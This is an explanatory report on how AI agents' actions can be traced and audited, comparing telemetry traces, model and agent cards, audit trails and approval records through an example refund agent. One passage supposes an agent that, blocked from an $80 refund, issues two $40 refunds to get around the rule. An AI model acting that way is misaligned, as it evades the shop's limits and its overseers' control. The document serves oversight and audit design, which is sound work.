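*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system of six agents that help engineers query and chart data about their IT systems. One agent, the orchestrator, sends tasks to the others over A2A, the protocol for delegation between agents. Five of the six record their model calls and tool calls with software that builds on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. The system does not yet pass trace context between agents, so an engineer who wants to follow a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached.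 Siddharth and colleagues write that passing the context over A2A would let engineers follow a request directly.

They don't report how well the join works. Joining the logs could be difficult, because the agents can work in parallel. If two engineers send requests a few seconds apart, the entries for both will be mixed in several logs, and timestamps may not be enough to separate them. The agent that generates data schemas is also missing from the list of five agents that record their calls, so even correctly joined logs would lack its steps.

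A message between agents can also get lost or arrive late. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records one span when an agent sends a message and another when the recipient gets it. Both spans can hold the message's id and a hash, a short code that software computes from the text. If the hashes match, an investigator can be confident, without reading the text, that it arrived unchanged. If the trace has a send span but no receive span, either the message or the record of its arrival is missing.

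Seyedghorban and colleagues also used the tool to add faults. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, they delayed one message by a second, running each of 30 programming tasks five times. The delayed runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for much of the average. The agents also work differently from run to run, so some of the extra time may be unrelated to the delay. If the delay does spread from one agent to the next, an engineer who had only the last agent's log could easily look for the cause in the wrong place.

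### Other formats

**OpenInference** is an older set of conventions for model and agent spans, from the monitoring company Arize. It uses OpenTelemetry's format and identifiers but different attribute names. On a tool span, for example, `openinference.span.kind` is `TOOL`, whereas OpenTelemetry's operation name is `execute_tool`. If the shop used OpenInference and the payment company used OpenTelemetry's conventions, their spans could still form one tree, but it would contain two sets of attribute names.

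OpenInference records inputs and outputs unless the developer hides them, so the 80-dollar amount would normally be in the trace. It also has a span kind for guardrails, which are automatic checks on a model's inputs or outputs. Arize's *Tracing for MCP Client-Server Applications* (April 2025) announced instrumentation that passes trace context from MCP clients to servers. OpenTelemetry did not yet have conventions for MCP.

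**PROV-AGENT**, a research model from 2025, records where data came from. It extends PROV, a W3C standard that links pieces of data to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or software responsible. A trace shows that the order lookup came before the refund. A provenance record could also show that the lookup produced the order details, that a model call used them, and that the same call produced the refund request. This would help an investigator find the source of a wrong amount. But it would show only that the model's input included the order details, not that they determined its answer.

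**Coding agents** can export records of permission decisions, which the standard conventions lack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can emit an event that gives the tool's name, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and whether a person or a setting made the decision. OpenAI's Codex has a similar event. A shop that wanted its refund traces to show approvals could copy this design, but it would have to define its own event.

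**Model providers** can export traces from their side. Anthropic began a public beta of this in October 2026, covering the Messages API, Claude Managed Agents and the Claude SDKs, according to Smith. A harness sends input to the model through the Messages API. If the shop runs its own harness, the refund tool runs outside Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic can observe only the model's refund request and whatever result the harness sends back. With Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the agent, so it can record more of the loop.

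### Who holds the refund's spans

If the payment company runs an MCP server and keeps the shop's trace id, the full tree could look like this. The payment company's two lowest spans are invented.

```
Span                                     Recorded by
invoke_agent customer-service            shop
├── chat model-a                         shop
├── execute_tool look_up_order           shop
├── chat model-a                         shop
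├── execute_tool issue_refund            shop
│   └── tools/call issue_refund          payment company
│       ├── check_fraud                  payment company
│       └── send_to_bank                 payment company
└── chat model-a                         shop
```

The model's provider may hold its own records of the three model calls.

The shop is unlikely to see the whole tree. Google Cloud lets customers trace their agents' calls to MCP servers that it runs, and its rules suggest what an outside company might share. According to Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace*, a server can produce one span for a tool call, but none for the steps inside it. It produces this span only if the caller marked the request as recorded and the request passed authentication, authorisation and other internal checks. Under the same rules, the shop would see the payment company's `tools/call`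 span but not the fraud check or the transfer. If the payment company rejected the request as unauthorised, the shop would get no span from it.

How the shop can match its records with the payment company's depends on what that company does with the trace id:

| Payment company's practice | What the shop can read | How to match the records |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the trace id and shares spans | Its own spans and the shared ones | Tracing software does it automatically |
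| Keeps the trace id but shares nothing | Only its own spans | The shop gives the company the trace id and asks it to search |
| Starts a new trace | Only its own spans | By payment reference, or by order number, amount and time |

A payment reference is the most reliable substitute for a shared trace id. The refund tool would probably return one, but the shop's trace contains it only if content capture is on. With default settings, the shop would have little more than the time of the call, which may not be enough to identify the refund because the payment company might have processed dozens for the shop in the same minute.

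The payment company's records can confirm that it sent 80 dollars to the customer. They probably won't contain the 50-dollar rule or a manager's approval, because both are internal to the shop, which would have to record them itself.

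## What does a card tell that a trace cannot, and the reverse?

A card describes what an agent's developer intended, tested and allowed, while a trace records what the agent did in one run. A reader needs both to judge the 80-dollar refund, because the 50-dollar limit belongs in the card and the amount refunded belongs in the trace.

In the table below, "card" means model cards, system cards and agent cards together. Few single cards contain everything in the column.

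| Question | Card | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent for? | Intended uses, and sometimes excluded ones | With content capture, the agent's instructions and the customer's request |
| What tests did it undergo before release? | Tests and results, if the developer published them | Nothing |
| What are its known limits? | Limits that the developer found and chose to publish | Only a limit that this run happened to reach |
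| Which tools may it use? | The declared tools | With content capture, the tools that the harness offered to the model |
| Which tools did it use? | Nothing | Every tool call that someone instrumented |
| Which version ran? | The version that the author described | The agent's version, if the shop set one, and usually the model's dated name |
| Who approved the action? | At most, the rule on when a person must approve | Nothing, unless the shop added its own field or event |
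| What changed in the world? | Effects that the developer expected | With content capture, the tool's response, such as "success" |

A card applies to a run only if both concern the same version. If the card describes version 1.3.0 and the trace shows 1.4.0, the card's test results may not hold for that run. Even together, a card and a trace can't confirm that the customer got the money.

### The case for runtime records

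*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that cards are too static to hold anyone to account, because model cards and similar documents "remain snapshots at a point in time". People often compile a card by hand for a release, and the system keeps changing afterwards.

In one example, Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters find the recommended mortgage unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved them. In many companies, according to Ojewale and colleagues, these facts are scattered across software logs, configuration files and e-mails.

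They propose an audit trail, a chronological record that starts when a company trains or selects a model and continues through deployment and any incidents. These are its main event types:

| Source | Events |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | `FineTuneStart`, `EpochEnd`, `Evaluation`, `CheckpointSaved`, `ArtifactRegistered` |
| Deployment | `DeploymentStarted`, `DeploymentCompleted`, `RolloutChanged`, `ServingConfigChanged` |
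| Operation | `InferenceRequestMetadata`, `InferenceResponseMetadata`, `GuardrailTriggered`, `DriftDetected`, `IncidentOpened`, `IncidentResolved` |
| Human decisions | `Approval`, `RiskWaiver`, `Attestation` |

All events share a core of fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A decision event also records the reasons, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. An industry could add requirements to this core, such as an approval event before any deployment is complete.

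In the shop's trail, an approval event might show that the head of customer service allowed version 1.4.0 to issue refunds, provided a manager approves any above $50. A `ServingConfigChanged` event could show that someone rewrote the agent's instructions two weeks later, even if the version number stayed the same.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library, `llm-audit-trail`, to show that companies can add such a trail to existing software. One part attaches to Hugging Face's training software and logs each stage of a training run. Another attaches to a web service and logs how long each request took, with hashes of the request and response. Managers and compliance staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line program, so they don't have to touch the application's code. Everything goes into one file, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one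 so that software can detect later changes.

The library is a proof of concept. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how auditors and regulators would use such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. They also point out that a sequence of events doesn't show that one event caused another.

The trail has a more basic gap for agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) objects that the trail follows the life of a model and not the run of an agent. It has no event types for tool calls, retries or hand-overs between agents, and its approvals concern things like datasets and deployments. The shop could use the trail to find out who let the agent issue refunds at all, but not who approved this refund. For that it would need a trace that records the approval, and preferably the deployment's identifier, so that an investigator could match the trace to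 the trail.

### The case for cards

A shop that is still choosing an agent has no traces of its own. A supplier could offer traces from other clients, but these might contain the clients' business secrets and complaints from their customers, which is why runtime records usually stay private. Developers can publish a card without exposing anyone's data, so a buyer can compare several agents before paying for one, and a regulator can raise objections before an agent starts issuing refunds.

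Cards can also cover dangers that no run has shown yet, which matters for harms too serious to discover from a trace, such as an agent helping with a biological weapon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

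The argument also applies to rare faults in routine work. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer in 1 run out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 traces contain no example is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. A developer who suspects the fault can recreate the conditions for it thousands of times before release and publish the results on the card.

All this depends on the card's author being honest, keeping the card up to date and knowing how people will use the agent. On many business platforms, no single author knows enough. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company selling a platform for building agents can't anticipate every use of it, and a business that builds an agent on it can't inspect the underlying model.

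HubSpot's Breeze, one of these platforms, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but the person who sets up the agent can change this, and agents that start automatically can act in the background without approval. If the shop built its refund agent on a platform like this, the platform's card could correctly describe approval as the default even though the shop's agent paid out 80 dollars without anyone's approval.

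### What developers publish about their agents

The AI Agent Index surveys this kind of documentation. Its latest edition covers agents on the market at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. Each agent had to be open to the public, suitable for general tasks and able to make at least three tool calls on its own, and it had to have a large audience or a major developer. The sample has 13 business platforms, 12 chat products and 5 browser agents. The shop's refund agent would be closest to the business platforms.

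The researchers looked for public information about each agent in 45 fields, including the tools it can use, the actions that need a person's approval, how users can see what it did, and how the developer tested it. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were much larger in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. In those eight fields, 66 percent of entries were empty for business platforms, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products.

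Some of the counts bear directly on cards and traces:

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summaries of reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
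| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is generous, because for Claude Code's safety tests the Index refers to a section on misuse by agents in the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model. In a case study, the same paper counts only two systems with a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

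Safety disclosure is only somewhat better for agents that need little human involvement. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), 13 of the 30 agents have what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only 4 of those 13 disclose any safety evaluations of the agent's behaviour.

An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, but the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. The researchers read documents and tried demonstrations but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers made substantive comments.

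The trace figures come from the same public documents, so they show how many developers describe a way for users to follow an agent's actions, but not how complete the traces are. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. A shop that bought such a platform might learn only after a disputed refund that it had no trace to examine.

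More recently, *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) analysed reports that 31 organisations made under a framework supporting the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 describe specific ways of identifying risks from them. Only 8 describe assessing the agent's tools, data and connected systems as well as the model. A refund agent's main risk is its access to the payment service, which an assessment of the model alone could miss. These figures don't show whether documentation has improved since the Index, because the organisations are a different group and describe their own practices.

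### A card about the agent's records

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, which describes the records an agent system keeps. The first five of its six questions match the five properties they think an auditable system needs, and the sixth is about what happens when logs go missing.

They fill in a card for Aegis, their own program, which intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The right-hand column below applies the card's questions to the shop's refund agent with default OpenTelemetry settings.

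| Question | Aegis | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and the decision on each | Tool calls, with names and times but no amounts |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Model calls and tool calls, but not approvals |
| Which rules can software check? | Rules that the user configures | Not the 50-dollar rule |
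| Who can it show was responsible? | Whatever made the call, its session and part of any earlier delegation | The agent, but not a manager |
| What protects the record from changes? | Digital signatures and linked hashes | Whatever the shop's telemetry store provides |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The shop asks the payment company |

A buyer could read the right-hand column in a minute and see that the agent, as configured, produces no proof that anyone approved a refund. The shop could then turn on content capture and add an approval event before the agent handles any money. Without the card, the shop would probably discover the problem during its first dispute.

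Nian and colleagues want safety papers and benchmarks to include the card, and marketplaces for agents' add-on skills to require similar information before publication. They also suggest that agent frameworks generate part of the card automatically from their settings. That seems the most useful of these ideas, because a generated card is less likely to go out of date than one written by hand. But settings show only what the software should record. If a developer forgot to instrument the refund tool, the generated card could still list tool calls as covered.

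The card is also untested as a way to prepare for an audit. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and the evidence in their paper comes from tools they built themselves.

### A card with rules that software can check

An Auditability Card describes the evidence but doesn't contain the shop's rules. *Policy Cards*, whose proposal is for a machine-readable document that does, defines ten sections:

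| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner and dates |
| `scope` | The deployment, people and jurisdictions that the card covers |
| `applicable_policies` | Relevant laws and internal policies |
| `controls` | Rules on what the agent may do, with any exceptions |
| `obligations` | Things the agent must always do, such as record a customer's consent |
| `monitoring` | Events and fields to log, how long to keep them, and when to review them |
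| `kpis_thresholds` | Performance targets, and failures serious enough to trigger a review |
| `change_management` | How people may change the card |
| `assurance_mapping` | Links to standards and the EU AI Act |
| `references` | Related documents, such as model cards |

Each rule in `controls` names who is acting, the action, what it affects and a condition. It then gives one of three effects, `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`. It can also list the evidence that the system must record. The shop's rule might look like this:

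```
id                  AR-REFUND-OVER-50
subject             agent
action              issue_refund
resource            payment
condition           amount > 50
effect              require_escalation
evidence_required   order_id, amount, approver_id, approved_at
```

The shop would use the card in three stages, which the paper calls Declare, Do and Audit. Before deployment, software checks that the card is valid, and the shop stores the card's version and a checksum. During a run, the system compares each proposed action with the rules. It would hold the 80-dollar refund, ask a manager and log the four pieces of evidence. Afterwards, audit software replays the log and compares it with the card.

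The paper allows either a separate gateway or the agent itself to apply the rules. For refunds, the gateway is safer because a model that misreads a customer's message might also misread the rule, or a customer might persuade it to make an exception.

A valid card can still contain rules that miss cases or conflict. The paper's main example is a bank's payments agent, which may pay up to 2,000 to someone the customer has paid before if the payment passes identity and risk checks. It must escalate a payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee. None of the rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee. If the customer's location looks wrong, an otherwise normal payment of 500 to a known payee meets the conditions of both the `allow` rule and the `require_escalation` rule.

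The paper's validator checks for missing fields, impossible dates and mismatches between sections, but none of its listed checks looks for gaps or conflicts between rules. The shop would have to find those by testing its rules on sample refunds, including one of exactly 50 dollars.

### Comparing declared tools with observed tools

The shop can run a simple check even with an ordinary card. Suppose the card for version 1.4.0 declares three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `ask_manager`, which sends a manager a request for approval. The shop draws 1,000 traces at random from one month's runs of that version and uses software to collect the tool names from the spans. The results below are hypothetical.

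| Tool | On the card? | Traces that include it |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Yes | 940 |
| `issue_refund` | Yes | 212 |
| `ask_manager` | Yes | 0 |
| `change_address` | No | 3 |

The three traces with `change_address` show that the agent's software recorded calls to a tool whose name the card doesn't list. They don't show why the card and the traces differ. The shop's developers may have added the tool and forgotten to update the card. If the tool comes from an outside MCP server, the server's operator may have added it without anyone at the shop knowing. Or the card may list the same tool under a different name.

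The shop would need to find out who added the tool and whether the three addresses really changed. If someone authorised the tool, the shop should correct the card; otherwise, it should remove the tool from the agent.

The zero for `ask_manager` could be more serious. It would be harmless if all 212 refunds were for 50 dollars or less, but default traces don't include the amounts. With content capture on, the shop might find that 30 refunds were above the limit, and that either managers approved them some other way or they went out without approval.

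Suppose `change_address` had not appeared, so that every tool in the traces was on the card. If the instrumentation covers every tool, the shop can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of that month's runs used an undeclared tool. With 100,000 runs a month, that could still be almost 300. If the instrumentation is incomplete, the match is much weaker evidence, because a tool that nobody instrumented can't appear as a mismatch.

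A match also doesn't show that the agent used its tools properly. The 80-dollar refund would pass this check even if nobody had approved it, because `issue_refund` is on the card. The check is even weaker for agents with very broad tools. For example, the Index's entry for Claude Code lists its possible actions as the file system, bash commands and MCP. Almost anything a program can do on a computer fits that description, so comparing tool names would rarely find a mismatch.

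The shop could check approvals too if it adopted the Policy Card rule and logged the required evidence. Suppose a second sample of 1,000 traces contains 30 refunds above 50 dollars, and 28 of them have an approver's id. The other two are either breaches of the rule or approvals that the software failed to record, and the shop would have to ask the managers on duty which. It should also look up the 28 ids in its staff list, in case some belong to an automatic check rather than a person.

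## What must a record contain to show who was responsible?

A record can show who was responsible for the 80-dollar refund if an auditor can use it to establish what the agent did and in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, and whose authority it acted on. The auditor also needs a reason to trust the record.

Nian and colleagues, who proposed the Auditability Card, built a framework around these requirements in April 2026. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with a policy and to assign responsibility if it didn't. They call a system auditable if it produces enough trustworthy evidence to do both. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

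### The audit verdict

In this framework, an audit of one action ends in a verdict with five parts:

```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)
```

| Part | Meaning | In the refund case | Dimension of auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s` | The action | A refund of 80 dollars on order 5512 | Action recoverability |
| `c` | The context in which it happened | After the order lookup, with or without an approval | Lifecycle coverage |
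| `ν` | "Comply" or "violate", under a stated policy | Whether the refund met the 50-dollar rule | Policy checkability |
| `r` | The responsible component or chain | The agent, any manager who approved, and whoever gave the agent its powers | Responsibility attribution |
| `σ` | Whatever protects the record from changes | For example, a digital signature | Evidence integrity |

A record can fail on any one dimension while meeting the others. Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund, the harness blocks it, and the agent then issues two $40 refunds. A record of only the two completed refunds describes both accurately and shows each within the limit. The auditor also needs a record of the blocked attempt to see that the agent got around the rule.

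Nian and colleagues argue that five dimensions are enough because other candidates either fall under one of them, as timeliness does, or limit how people may collect evidence, as privacy does. They offer no formal proof of this.

### Measuring the five dimensions

The framework uses seven metrics to determine whether a run is auditable. The table applies them to a refund that a manager approved by e-mail, in an uninstrumented program. The run has three relevant actions (the lookup, the approval and the refund), and each is its own phase. The example assumes the shop has three rules: the agent must look up an order before any refund, must not refund more than the customer paid, and must get approval for refunds above 50 dollars.

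| Metric | What it measures | Default trace | With content capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Share of relevant actions in the record | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the necessary fields, for actions in the record | 0.45 | 1 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases | 1 step | 1 step |
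| Structural policy decidability rate | Share of rules that the record can settle | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Attribution completeness | Share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Integrity strength | Protection against changes, from none to signed | Depends on the store | Depends on the store |

If the lookup needs four fields (tool name, time, order number and order details) and the refund needs five (tool name, time, order number, amount and result), the default trace has a fidelity of 0.45, the average of 2/4 and 2/5, because it keeps two fields for each. Content capture adds the missing fields, but it can't add an action that was never recorded.

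A chain of responsibility runs from whatever carried out the action back to whoever originally authorised or requested it. The metrics count links only up to the first gap. If the record names the refund tool and the head of customer service but not the agent between them, they count only the tool.

Three other metrics describe the quality of an audit but don't affect whether a run passes. They are the time between a violation and when it can be detected from the record, the average length of the recovered chains, and the time needed to verify the record's integrity.

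Each company has to set its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing them. High averages can also mislead. An agent that records 999 of its 1,000 payments has an action coverage rate of 0.999, but the missing payment may be the one in dispute. The shop can't calculate this rate from its traces alone, because they don't show how many payments are missing. It would need a second source, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

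### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework covers only structural policies, meaning rules like the 50-dollar one that software can check from recorded fields. It does not cover a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what the text reveals.

Checking a structural policy can give three results: comply, violate, or undecidable, which has the symbol ⊥. Proposition 1 in the paper states that a rule is undecidable if no relevant step records a field that the rule needs, however many other events the log contains. In symbols:

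```
If S_π is not empty, and there is a field f in F_π such that
     f ∉ F̂(s; L)   for every step s in S_π,
then π(L) = ⊥
```

Here `π` is the rule and `L` is the record. `F_π` is the set of fields the rule requires, and `S_π` is the set of steps that could supply them. `F̂(s; L)` is the set of fields about step `s` that an auditor can recover from the record.

In the proof, the auditor can decide the rule only if the fields recovered from all the relevant steps together include everything in `F_π`. If `f` is missing from every step, it is missing from the combined set, so the auditor can't decide the rule. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep. It matters in practice because when developers choose what to record, they also determine which rules anyone can check later.

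The refund rule needs two fields, the amount and the approval. The relevant steps are the refund and any approval that came before it. Default OpenTelemetry settings record neither field, so the rule is undecidable. It remains undecidable with content capture, which adds the amount but not the approval. Recording ten times as many model calls would not change this.

| Amount in the record | Approval in the record | Result |
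|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | Undecidable |
| 80 dollars | Missing, and no complete log of approvals exists | Undecidable |
| 80 dollars | Missing from a complete log of approvals | Violate |
| 80 dollars | Present, with a time before the payment | Comply |
| 40 dollars | Missing | Comply |

The last row shows that the proposition is too strict if `F_π` is the same for every refund. The 40-dollar refund would then be undecidable because the approval is missing, even though the amount alone is enough to decide it. The proposition works if `F_π` contains only the fields needed to decide each case.

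The second and third rows differ only in whether the log of approvals is complete. To prove a violation, the shop needs a log that would have contained the approval if there had been one.

### Does OpenTelemetry have a field for approvals?

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's published list of generative AI attributes, has 50 entries apart from the deprecated ones. None records an approval, a policy decision, or the authority under which an agent acted. The closest entries are for evaluations, which can label an output "pass" or "fail" but have no field for the person who made a decision or their authority to make it. The list marks all 50 entries as moved to a new repository, so any later additions would appear there.

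*the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, an unsigned commentary from TinyFish, argues that the conventions suit developers looking for bugs. An auditor would want a field that ties an approval to the specific action it authorised. *AIREP* (2026), which proposes a format for evidence about individual decisions, says that a span alone doesn't show that anyone had authority for an action or that the action took effect.

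Microsoft has added some of the missing fields to its own OpenTelemetry software, including a type of span for guardrails. The span records the guardrail's decision and can include the id, name and version of the policy behind it. Microsoft says this span should sit beneath the model call or tool call that the guardrail protects. The shop could use it to show that software checked the refund against version 3 of the 50-dollar rule. The version matters because the limit might have been 100 dollars a month earlier. But the span would show only the result of an automatic check, so the shop would still need evidence of the manager's approval.

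### Matching an approval to a refund

An "approved: true" field doesn't show what the manager approved. It could have been a refund of 8 dollars, or a refund on a different order.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar problem with an invented firm whose agent sends e-mails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external e-mail with an attachment before the agent sends it. Three systems keep separate records: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail. Three of the e-mails have different results:

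| E-mail | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `tx-19` | The server recorded a person's approval for the same recipient and file four seconds before delivery | Complies |
| `tx-23` | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission for the e-mail | Violates |
| `tx-31` | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |

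Someone may well have clicked "yes" in the chat window for `tx-23`, but the agent's own log is the only record of the click, and the policy requires a permission from the server. Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations don't count as authorisation on their own. The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient or the amount of a refund.

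The shop's approval record should therefore name the order and the largest amount the manager allowed, and it should come from a system the agent can't write to. If the manager approved 80 dollars and the agent refunded 800, an auditor could see that the approval didn't cover the refund.

A general claim, such as "a manager approves every refund above 50 dollars", is much easier to disprove than to support, because one refund that clearly lacked approval disproves it. To support it, the shop has to show that its records include every such refund and that each one had approval. If the shop has matching approvals for 500 of these refunds but the payment company made 503, the approvals don't prove the claim.

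### Whose authority did the agent use?

An agent may have permissions from several people. Suppose the head of customer service lets it refund up to 50 dollars without approval, and the product safety manager separately lets it refund up to 200 dollars for recalled kettles. A trace of an 80-dollar refund for a kettle could fit either permission. The refund needed a manager's approval only under the first, and a different person is answerable in each case.

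In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) call each of these permissions a delegation. They prove that ordinary logs and traces can't, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to. They argue that if no field identifies the delegation, an investigator can reassign an action from one delegation to another without contradicting anything in the telemetry.

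The paper's example doesn't illustrate this. It has six actions in two traces, and it compares assigning all of trace A to one delegation with assigning all the Google Drive actions to that delegation. But trace A contains exactly the Drive actions, so the two assignments are the same. The general result still holds because it doesn't depend on the example.

The shop could add a delegation id to every span. Mishra and Sharad argue that it would also need rules on who may issue ids, a way to record that one agent passed its authority to another, and a way to tell an action taken without a delegation from one whose telemetry is missing. A conversation id can't replace the delegation id, since one permission may cover thousands of conversations.

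The agent also needs its own login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent uses a person's credentials, later logs won't show whether the agent or the person acted. If the shop's agent used a manager's account with the payment company, the payment log would list the manager as the issuer of refunds they had never seen.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the instruction behind an action, the agent's authority and when it expires, the chain of delegation at the time of the call, and the policy decision with the matching rule and approval status. For the refund, the shop could add a small set of fields like these, whose names and values are invented:

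```
refund.order_id             5512
refund.amount               80.00
delegation.id               customer-service-07
delegation.issued_by        head of customer service
policy.id                   AR-REFUND-OVER-50
policy.version              3
approval.id                 ap-901
approval.approver_id        manager-14
approval.order_id           5512
approval.max_amount         80.00
approval.decided_at         14:01:20
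```

With these fields and the time of the payment, an auditor could check the refund without reading the customer's messages. This partly answers the objection that audit records are too expensive or invasive. Nian and colleagues recommend recording only fields chosen for the policies that matter.

This information is much harder to recover afterwards. Nian and colleagues tested a method from their own group that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates. An auditor with the right key can use the signal to estimate which agent wrote which passage, even without logs. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy in identifying the right agent was only 22 to 24 percent, although other methods reached 4 percent at most. Even perfect attribution would identify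 only the agent that wrote a refund request and not the person who authorised it.

### Is having a trace enough?

Telemetry conventions specify what software should record, but as *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) points out, they don't establish whether anyone can reconstruct a decision from that record. The benchmark *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, June 2026) tests how badly someone can go wrong by assuming that a record is sufficient because it exists.

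The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases. They combine eight kinds of evidence, including provenance graphs, signed delegations and logs from tool firewalls, with eight conditions. In one condition the evidence is complete. In the others, software damages it in a fixed way:

- It removes the delegation, the policy or the context, such as the model's version.
- It makes the recorded identities conflict.
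- It breaks links in the record.
- It leaves only the final action, or only documents written afterwards.

A case counts as sufficient only if the evidence establishes every property that the question about the decision requires, such as who acted, on whose authority, or under which policy. Solozobov compared five simple rules with a scorer that checks each property separately. A rule "overclaims" if it classifies a record as sufficient when a necessary property is missing or unclear.

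| Record counts as sufficient if | Cases called sufficient | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a trace | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| It contains data in a valid format | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| It contains a ledger entry, such as a signed log record | 40 of 64 | 32 (50%) |
| It contains four kinds of document, including a card and an audit trail | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| It passes a validator for its kind of evidence | 8 of 64 | 0 |
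| The scorer finds every necessary property | 8 of 64 | 0 |

The 75 percent figure is weak evidence about real agents. By design, 56 of the 64 cases are insufficient. The trace rule was wrong on 48 of those and right on the other 8 only because no trace remained. If half the cases had been complete, the same rule would have overclaimed on about 43 percent. The result also follows almost directly from the design, because a rule that looks only for a trace will miss the deletion when software removes the approval and keeps the trace.

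The benchmark also does not show that checking each property works better than a strict checklist. Two of the simple rules avoided overclaiming as well as the scorer, which is based on Solozobov's own model of decision evidence. The scorer judged only 56 percent of individual properties correctly, while guessing between "sufficient" and "insufficient" would get about 50 percent right. It correctly judged the evidence of whose authority the agent acted under in 32 of 64 cases, no better than guessing.

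Solozobov is the benchmark's only author, and fixed rules produced all its labels. Two automatic passes over the labels agreed perfectly, which shows that software can apply the rules consistently but not that human auditors would agree with them. He acknowledges most of these limits and says the benchmark doesn't estimate how often such gaps occur in practice. To find that out, someone would have to give auditors real traces and ask them to settle real disputes.

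### Blocking against auditing

Audit evidence can seem to come too late. Even a perfect record of an improper refund doesn't bring the money back, so the shop might do better to spend its effort preventing such refunds. The case for prevention is even stronger when an agent can delete a database.

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but they argue that records are still needed. Someone may have to explain why the system blocked an action, trace an action that it allowed, or find out who overrode a block. They also expect records to remain necessary even with better-trained models, because failures can come from a changed outside service or a person's mistaken approval.

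Their test of Aegis, their program for checking tool calls before they run, supports part of this reply. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks but also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). At that rate, a shop with 10,000 legitimate refund requests a month would wrongly stop about 120 of them, and its staff would need records to correct those mistakes. The perfect score against attacks is weaker evidence because the attacks were a small, selected set. Blocking also works only against problems that somebody has written a rule for, whereas an investigator can use an old record to answer new questions if it has the necessary fields.

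Records can't replace blocking prohibited actions either. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traccia*, a paper describing their company's governance product, that logging an action does not enforce a policy.

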